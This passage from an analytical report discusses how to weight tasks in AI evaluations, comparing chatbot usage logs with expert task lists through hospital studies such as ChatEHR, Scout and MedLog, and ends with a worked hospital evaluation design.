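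The amount of computing a task uses can be a poor guide to its value, although companies record it automatically. Anthropic measures it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A typical conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Conversations linked to better-paid occupations also tend to use more, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Weighting a medical test by tokens would be dangerous, because checking a drug interaction can prevent a death and take only two sentences.

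### Work that never reaches the logs

A doctor who receives an invented reference from an AI system may try once more and then go back to searching by hand. The logs would contain only two requests, even though the doctor needs references every week.

Rules keep other work out of the logs. A hospital may forbid staff from pasting patient records into a chatbot, or allow this only through a business account. OpenAI's study covers only consumer accounts. Google left out Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace because, according to InternetUA, it keeps no logs of them. The most sensitive professional work is therefore especially likely to be missing.

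Records of AI use leave out people who have no access to a good AI system or do not want one. Google found that AI use was 2.68% higher for every 1% increase in an occupation's median pay. On that estimate, an occupation that pays 10% more than another would have about 29% more use. Weights based on use therefore favour well-paid work, even if nobody has decided that they should. Women made up only 12% of the Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their sessions. Compared with men in similar occupations, they used Claude Code less and spent more time in chat. The survey doesn't represent all users, but a more balanced user base could well produce a different task list.

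A chatbot's logs also leave out work done with other software. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined Google's Gemini logs with a survey of more than 600 scientists and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures. The scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They used chatbots for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data, so the Gemini logs alone would give a misleading picture of what scientists use AI for.

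Finally, the conversation usually ends before anyone uses the answer. Mrs Novak may misread the letter and miss her second test, but the log ends with Claude's draft. Since January 2026, Anthropic (2026) has reported estimates of how often Claude succeeds, based on Claude's own judgments of the transcripts. These judgments can catch an obvious failure but not a polished letter with the wrong date. Microsoft instead used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but treated them cautiously because few conversations are rated, and those that are may be unusual.

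### Why weighting by present use is circular

Weighting tasks by how often people bring them to AI favours the tasks that AI already does well enough to attract users. For example, researchers in Anthropic's study of scientists used a language model to score how well AI could in theory do each research task. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), says that scientists used Claude for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks two to four times as much as those tasks' share of research time would suggest, and almost never for the lowest-scoring fifth, which included most physical tasks. Scientists rated generating ideas and collecting data as most important to their results, but used Claude little for either.

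Suppose the tasks that AI does best take up 20% of scientists' time, and a model scores 90% on them and 40% on everything else. Weighted by time, its overall score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If those tasks make up 60% of requests to AI, three times their share of scientists' time, weighting by use gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. The score is 20 points higher when weighted by use because scientists have learned which tasks to avoid giving the model.

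Weighting tasks by use can also hide progress. Suppose a model scores 90% on easier tasks, which make up 60% of scientists' requests, and 40% on harder ones, for a weighted score of 70%. A new model still scores 90% on the easier tasks but raises the score on the harder ones to 60%. Scientists respond by bringing it more of the harder tasks, which grow to 70% of requests. With updated weights, the new model scores 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%, one point less than the old model, although it is better at some tasks and worse at none. With the old weights, it would have scored 78%. Evaluators who want to compare models over time therefore need to keep the weights fixed, or at least report both results.

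People use AI for tasks partly because it can do them, but also because the tasks are frequent, tedious or easy to describe in writing. A Stanford University team that studied Claude conversations found that over half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Present use is also the right basis for some decisions. For example, a company that wants to know whether a new model will serve its existing customers should test what those customers ask for. The circularity of testing AI on tasks people already give it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

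### Who controls the logs

The Stanford team was one of three outside groups that Anthropic allowed to study its logs in 2026. The others were from the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that without such access, outsiders have to choose between companies' published analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions, and public collections of conversations, which contain more casual use.

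The three research teams chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic selected the teams, partly because it already knew them, and paid for the analysis. The teams received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. In each study, Anthropic also edited or removed groups covering 3% to 4% of conversations and explained why.

These limits protect users, but they also make errors hard to find. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's own teams address this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers against the original text. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories for Claude's users, who ask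 for different things. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

Outsiders can check some results against other evidence. METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take without AI, and its estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. A similar check on task labels would need people who agree to share their conversations and say what they were working on. Even a few hundred volunteers could show how often a letter written by a doctor is labeled as a medical secretary's task.

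Open logs allow much fuller checks. The research institute Ai2 has released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its scientific search tools, along with records of which citations people clicked. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools* contrasts this release with the aggregate figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and others publish. Anyone can relabel Ai2's queries and see whether the task shares change. But the queries cover a narrow range of tasks, because people use a tool for finding papers to ask about papers.

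### A common record for medical AI

Medicine has an additional problem, because the records of AI use are scattered. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, cite a count of at least 377 American health systems and providers that had tried or adopted 70 generative AI tools from 49 companies by May 2025. They propose MedLog, a standard format in which every use of an AI model creates a record with nine fields:

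- technical details, such as the time
- the model and its version
- the user, who may be a person or another program
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- the model's intermediate work, such as its reasoning
- the output
- the outcome, where available
- feedback from users

The outcome field would fill the biggest gap in chatbot logs. Software can add it to the record later, so the entry for Mrs Novak's letter could show whether she had her second test. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are often delayed, stored elsewhere or hard to attribute to the AI system, and suggest recording how strong the link is between each outcome and the system.

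A trial at an intensive care unit in Bern shows how records of AI use can suggest tasks for an evaluation. The unit used a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the logs confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, so the unit stopped sending those to doctors. The logs also revealed a fault that staff could not see at the bedside. The model's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. An evaluator who knew this would include patients with old test results.

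The number of records is still a poor guide to importance. Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| Place | Use of AI | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicting deterioration in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Monitoring tetanus with wearable sensors | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reporting on the quality of sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicting whether patients will attend | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

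A test weighted by records would give 93% of the score to predicting attendance and 0.1% to tetanus.

MedLog also has no field for the task. The model's name identifies the task when a system does only one thing, such as monitoring tetanus. With a general chatbot, someone would have to work out the task from the inputs, for example that a doctor was explaining a test result, with the same risk of mislabelling. Letting users choose from a short list of tasks would help, though busy staff might pick the first option.

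MedLog would give hospitals their own records of AI use, so they would no longer have to rely on suppliers' accounts of it. Outsiders might not see much more than they do now, because the records can identify patients and staff. But hospitals that use the same format could run the same analysis and publish the totals, which would show whether a task list from one hospital also fits another.

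## How expert lists compare with recorded use

The closest comparison between an expert list and records of use is in medicine. Hospitals have published studies of what their staff ask AI systems to do, and two matched the requests to MedHELM's list of 121 tasks.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MedHELM, describe ChatEHR in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. ChatEHR is a chat tool inside Stanford's electronic health record that answers questions about a patient's chart. In September 2025, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and used the tool. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions for this period, but also 16,427 conversations with 23,633 responses, so a "session" is probably a single request.

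To sort the requests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote each one as a short task label. It could use an entry from MedHELM's list only if the meaning was identical, and otherwise it wrote a new label. Software then sorted the labels into 1,000 clusters and merged the most similar ones, which left 849. The researchers chose both the starting number and how similar two clusters had to be to merge, so 849 is not a count of the tasks clinicians have.

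Summaries made up 30.3% of requests. Another 27.6% were for record review, such as checking whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. Ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM. The table shows the five most common tasks and the share of user ratings for each that were positive.

| Task | Same wording in MedHELM's list? | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a patient's clinical history | No | 72.6% |
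| Reviewing cancer history | No | 74.2% |
| Reviewing heart history | No | 80.0% |
| Writing multidisciplinary team assessments | Yes | 91.7% |
| Identifying barriers to discharge | No | 95.6% |

The MedHELM clinicians' list includes "Create synopses of clinical documents", which is close to summarising a history but not identical. A looser matching rule would probably have found more than ten matches. The list has no obvious entry for looking up a single fact in a chart, although one of MedHELM's benchmarks tests this by asking questions about clinical notes.

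The labels are accurate enough to show that summaries and record review dominate, but not to rank the less common tasks. Two clinicians checked 100 requests and on average agreed with 73.5% of the task labels. Two others checked labels for the type of language task, such as summarising or answering a question, and agreed with 69.5%.

Shah and colleagues used early MedHELM results to help choose ChatEHR's models, but they found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the tool because no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people might ask it. So they had another model check 719 real summaries against the patients' charts. It found an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no basis in the chart and 1.60 that contradicted it. In an earlier pilot, a manual review found that errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, and the overall plan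 of care. Benchmark designers could use such findings to decide which errors their test cases should catch.

Even complete chat logs would not include some of ChatEHR's most valuable work. Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply fixed instructions to many charts without anyone typing a request. One looks for patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day. Shah and colleagues estimate that the freed beds bring in $2.4 million to $3.3 million a year. Their estimate for the whole chat tool is $2.2 million, assuming each request saves ten minutes.

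### Scout at Duke

Duke University's health system has a similar tool called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. Direct clinical care accounted for 92.5% of the tasks, research for 2.1% and administration for 1.1%. The most common operation was summarising (40.4%), followed by looking up facts (15.9%), drafting (15.7%), making a judgment or calculation (14.7%) and extracting data into set fields (10.9%).

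What people asked for depended on their role:

| Role | Tasks | How their requests differed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 30,657 | Half were for summaries (50.6%) |
| Doctors in training | 22,691 | Most data extraction (20.2%) and research (6.2%) |
| Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar roles | 14,564 | Most drafting (21.5%) |
| Registered nurses | 5,349 | Most judgments or calculations (43.4%) and administration (5.1%) |

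Duke did not include registered nurses when it opened Scout to the whole health system in July 2026. The 148 nurses in the study had joined through earlier trials and made 6.6% of the requests. If nurses had made half of all requests, with the same mix of tasks, the administrative share would have been about 3% instead of 1.1%. These nurses may not be typical, but the calculation shows how much a task's share can depend on who has access.

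A fifth of the users made 59% of the requests. Yeh and colleagues chose this fifth by tasks per active day, so the fifth with the most tasks overall must account for at least 59%. An evaluator who takes weights directly from these logs would mostly describe the habits of heavy users. Calculating each user's task shares and then averaging them across users would avoid this.

The 92.5% for direct care is probably too high. GPT-5.6 Luna, which labelled the requests, counted any request about a particular patient as clinical care unless the text clearly stated another purpose. If a doctor asked for a summary for an insurance form but didn't mention the form, the request counted as care. A physician helped develop and review the categories, but Yeh and colleagues did not estimate how accurate the labels were.

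### Why research looks overrepresented in MedHELM

Research assistance accounts for 6 of MedHELM's 35 benchmarks, or 17%, but only 2.1% of the tasks in Scout. These figures do not show that the experts behind MedHELM overestimated how much help clinicians want with research.

Scout works on one patient's chart at a time, and most research isn't done that way. About 25 of MedHELM's 121 tasks concern research, and many of them, such as screening papers for a review or helping with a grant application, require no chart, so a doctor would use a different tool for them. Of Scout's research requests, 62.3% were for judgments, such as whether a patient qualifies for a trial, and 34.7% were for data in set fields.

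The categories also differ. MedHELM groups benchmarks by the kind of work they test, while Yeh and colleagues classified each request by its apparent purpose and used clinical care as the default. A researcher's request for an ordinary summary of a study participant's history would probably not have counted as research.

The 17% reflects which datasets Bedi and colleagues could find or build, not anyone's judgment of importance. Finding out whether the experts overrated research would require asking them how much it should count and comparing their answers with how staff spend their time.

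### An earlier chatbot and a hospital in Brussels

*Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* examined 25,173 interactions between 3,913 users and a general chatbot at an academic medical center from December 2023 to May 2024. Medical research made up 8.7% of them, about four times its share in Scout. The most common task was writing for professional communication (23.9%), while note-taking (1.3%) and billing and coding (0.35%) were rare. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

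It also found a correlation of 0.75 between how often people used the chatbot for a task and how often the task appeared in published research. This compares use with what researchers chose to study, not with a panel's judgment. Even with this correlation, use and research coverage can still differ widely for individual tasks. Writing support, for example, was common in practice but rarely studied.

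The study attributes the low use for notes and billing to obstacles in workflow and implementation. Later experience at Stanford supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues report that users of SecureGPT, the hospital's earlier chatbot, had to copy and paste from the chart, which limited its use for summarising long records. With ChatEHR, which could read the chart directly, summaries became the most common request. The users and models had also changed, so direct chart access may not explain all of the growth in summaries.

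At a hospital in Brussels, use of an AI assistant roughly matched what doctors had said they wanted. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes workshops held before the assistant was built, in which doctors most often asked for easier access to information. After the hospital introduced the assistant for doctors, nurses and students, finding specific information made up 36.8% of 14,910 conversations, summaries 26.5%, note writing 20.7% and decision support 11.0%. The match is partly a result of the design, because the team built the assistant to meet the doctors' requests. When developers use a panel's predictions to decide what a tool can do, those predictions are more likely to match the logs.

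The Brussels logs also show the risk of relying on early users. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior doctors, 25.1% of conversations were about possible diagnoses. Across the hospital, decision support as a whole accounted for less than half that share.

### Office work missing from MedHELM

The best evidence that MedHELM's experts missed something comes from *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026), which studied 30,503 conversations with a chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital. The users were not on MedHELM's panel, and 98% of those whose role was known were not clinicians, defined here as people who diagnose, treat and prescribe. These non-clinicians included managers, schedulers, IT staff and nurses.

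Five of their uses were missing from MedHELM's list:

| Use | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Writing emails and documents | 53.9% |
| Summarising or reworking a text | 9.1% |
| Brainstorming | 6.7% |
| Technical support | 4.4% |
| Coding | 2.6% |
| Total | 76.7% |

Black and colleagues propose adding all five to the next version of MedHELM. The omission is understandable, because the 29 people surveyed for MedHELM were all clinicians. Doctors can describe a hospital's medical work well but know little about what its schedulers do. Black and colleagues note that doctors are only about one in 25 employees in American health care.

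However, 76.7% overstates how much the list missed, because "Writing emails and documents" describes a format, while MedHELM's tasks mostly describe a purpose. For example, one user asked for a letter appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug, which fits MedHELM's existing task "Correspond with insurers". Other requests would fit under drafting replies to patients or generating documents for them. One team member matched the categories to MedHELM by hand, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

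What the score is meant to describe determines whether an evaluation should add tasks that appear in recorded use but not on the expert list. A hospital that plans to buy one assistant for all its staff should test it on office emails. A benchmark of medical work can reasonably leave them out, as long as nobody reads its score as covering everything a hospital does.

### Workers' wishes and Claude use

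For work in general, Shao and colleagues compared workers' ratings in WORKBank with records of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Shao and colleagues suggest that use may lag behind workers' needs and be skewed towards early adopters and certain kinds of job.

That reading is plausible, but the figure alone is weak evidence for it. The ten occupations' share of Claude use is slightly higher than expected if they employ 1% of workers, but far lower than expected if they employ 10%. Computing also made up 37% of conversations in the first edition of Anthropic's index, the source of these records, so many groups of ten occupations outside computing would have a small share.

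The survey and the logs also measure different things. The workers rated complete automation, but in early 2025 most people used Claude as a chatbot, which usually helps with only part of a task. Someone who wants to automate an entire monthly report may not bother using a chatbot that can improve only two paragraphs of it.

### Which tasks AI could do and which people give it

A second comparison uses ratings of what AI could do. In a 2023 study, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave each O*NET task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In a 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic compared these scores with actual use of Claude. Language models could help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematics according to the scores, while Anthropic's measure of actual use covered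 33%.

Anthropic interprets the gap as unused potential and expects it to narrow as models improve and more people adopt them. It suggests that some tasks are missing from recorded use because of the models' limitations, and others because of legal constraints, the need for particular software or the time it takes to check the results. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information as fully feasible. Anthropic agrees, but it had not observed Claude doing this task.

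Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic calculated its measure. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically but only half if Claude helps a person do it. If programmers used Claude for all their tasks but always worked alongside it, the measure would reach only 50%. The measure also leaves out rarely observed tasks and everything people do with other companies' models.

Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as at least partly feasible accounted for 97% of Claude use, but many tasks with a high rating had little or no recorded use. The 97% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because computing makes up about a third of Claude use and nearly all computing work had a high rating.

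Such ratings are more useful to evaluators for deciding which tasks to include than for setting weights. A rating of 1 is a good reason to test a task even if nobody has yet given it to an AI system, but it doesn't indicate how often the task comes up or how much it matters.

User surveys can fill some of the gaps in the logs. Anthropic began a regular survey in April 2026 because it had little information about Claude's effects outside user sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than the measure of actual use suggested for their occupation.

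### Four explanations for a disagreement

An expert list and a log can disagree for four main reasons. Each calls for a different response, so evaluators need to find out which one applies before they change the list.

| Explanation | How to check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The categories do not match | Label the same requests using both sets of categories | The gap shrinks or disappears |
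| The tool cannot do the task | Check what the tool can access, then test the model with everything it needs | The tool lacks something essential, or the model fails even with everything it needs |
| Users have not tried it | Test the model, then show some users how to do the task | The model succeeds and those users start asking for it |
| The experts missed the task | Show it to people who do the job | They recognise it as a regular part of their work |

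It makes sense to check the categories first because two people could label 200 requests using both lists in a day or two. They should also measure how often they disagree, since a gap of three percentage points means little if they disagree on a quarter of the requests. In ChatEHR, "summarize this patient's history" and "what is this patient's history?" had the same medical label but different language labels, so wording alone can change a request's category.

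The next step is to list what data the tool can access and what it can do, because these limits affect what people ask it. Scout cannot search across patients, so its logs contain no requests to find every patient with a certain condition. ChatEHR's instructions restrict the model to answering from the chart, without filling gaps from general medical knowledge. Few people will keep asking it textbook questions, so a scarcity of them in its logs would not show that doctors have none.

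Even if the tool has the necessary access, the model may not be good enough at the task. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated how much of each job Claude can do, weighting tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance. It found that success rates fall as tasks get longer. A low success rate suggests that people avoid a task because the results are poor. But logs contain success rates only for tasks people have attempted, so evaluators have to test the others themselves.

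User ratings are a weak substitute for such tests. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied 74,729 interactions with a clinical assistant and found that users had rated only 1.6% of them (1,196). Residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more readily. The assistant could therefore fail regularly at a task that mostly residents do without drawing many complaints. Asking users to rate a small random sample of answers would produce more representative ratings.

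If the model passes the test and the tool has the access it needs, but nobody uses it for the task, the hospital could show a random half of the staff a worked example and compare the two halves' requests a month later. If requests rise only among those who saw the example, the others probably had not thought of trying it. If requests don't rise, people may have good reasons not to use the tool, such as enjoying the task or finding that checking the answer takes as long as doing the work, but the task still belongs in an evaluation of what AI can do.

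Finally, when a task is common in the logs but missing from the list, evaluators should ask people who do the work whether it belongs there. Frequency alone doesn't justify adding it, since users of the children's hospital's chatbot also asked for jokes and Tesla's share price. Evaluators should mix the task with others already on the list and a few invented ones, because people may agree too readily if asked about it alone.

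Expert lists and usage logs can disagree for several reasons at once. The logs may show no drug refills by Claude because it has no connection to the pharmacy's software, because the law requires a doctor's approval, or because such requests are logged under another task. Evaluators could give the model access to a simulated prescribing system. If it handles the refills correctly, its ability is not the obstacle. The task should then count in a forecast of what AI could take over, but not in a test of a product that cannot connect to the pharmacy's software.

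### A worked design that uses both

Suppose a hospital wants to compare AI models for the desk work that its doctors and nurses do with patients' charts. It already has a chart assistant with logs. It could combine the logs with expert judgment like this:

1. The hospital takes three months of requests and calculates each user's task shares. It averages these within each role, then weights the roles by their share of the hospital's desk work, so that heavy users and roles with early access don't dominate.
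2. It asks a random sample of staff how they divide their desk time, including tasks they never give to AI, and checks some of the answers by observation.
3. Two people match both sources to one task list and settle their disagreements.
4. A panel of doctors, nurses, clerks and patients looks for missing tasks. Its members see the list but not the request shares, so that they don't mistake rare requests for unimportant work.
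5. The hospital averages the request and time shares to get the weights. It tests rare but dangerous tasks separately, with many cases each.

The figures below are invented. The assistant cannot send anything to insurers, so staff do not use it for those letters.

| Task | Share of requests | Share of desk time | Weight | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a history | 45% | 25% | 35% | 90% |
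| Finding a fact in the chart | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Drafting notes and letters to patients | 20% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Checking eligibility for a programme or trial | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 60% |
| Writing to insurers | 0% | 10% | 5% | 30% |

The model scores 84.5% when weighted by requests, 73% when weighted by time and about 79% with the combined weights. The hospital should publish all three so that readers who care more about present use or about the whole job can choose the relevant figure. If the ranking of two models depends on the weights, the hospital should not present either as the clear winner.

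The panel also adds two tasks that hardly appear in either source. One is noticing that a test result belongs to another patient, a near miss that one doctor remembers. The other is reporting a drug dose that the notes describe in words. Clinicians testing a discharge summary at Duke found that the model sometimes misread such descriptions and added up the doses incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write notes could spot the error. Duke corrected the instructions before the summaries reached any patient's chart. The hospital in this example writes 100 cases for each task and reports the failures separately, beside the overall score.

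The list then needs regular revision. Shah and colleagues describe matching benchmark tasks to actual use as a continuing job, because new tasks may need new benchmarks. The hospital could follow a fixed schedule:

- **Every three months**, it checks the logs for new tasks. Any task that at least 20 people in two or more departments have requested goes to the panel.
- **Every year**, it repeats the time survey, convenes the panel with some new members and sets new weights.
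- **Whenever the tool gains or loses a function**, it reviews the affected tasks without waiting for the next date.

The hospital should remove a task from the list only when staff no longer do it or the hospital no longer wants the score to cover it. A lack of requests is not enough, because staff may not use the tool for a task it does badly. The thresholds above are a starting point, and a small hospital would need lower ones.

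Revising the weights also changes the scores. Suppose the assistant gains a connection to insurers, and letters to insurers rise from 0% to 8% of requests. Summaries fall to 40% and fact-finding to 27%, while the other shares and the division of desk time stay the same. The weight for insurer letters rises from 5% to 9%, and the same model's score falls from 78.8% to 76.4%. Reporting the model's score under both sets of weights would show that the model has not got worse.
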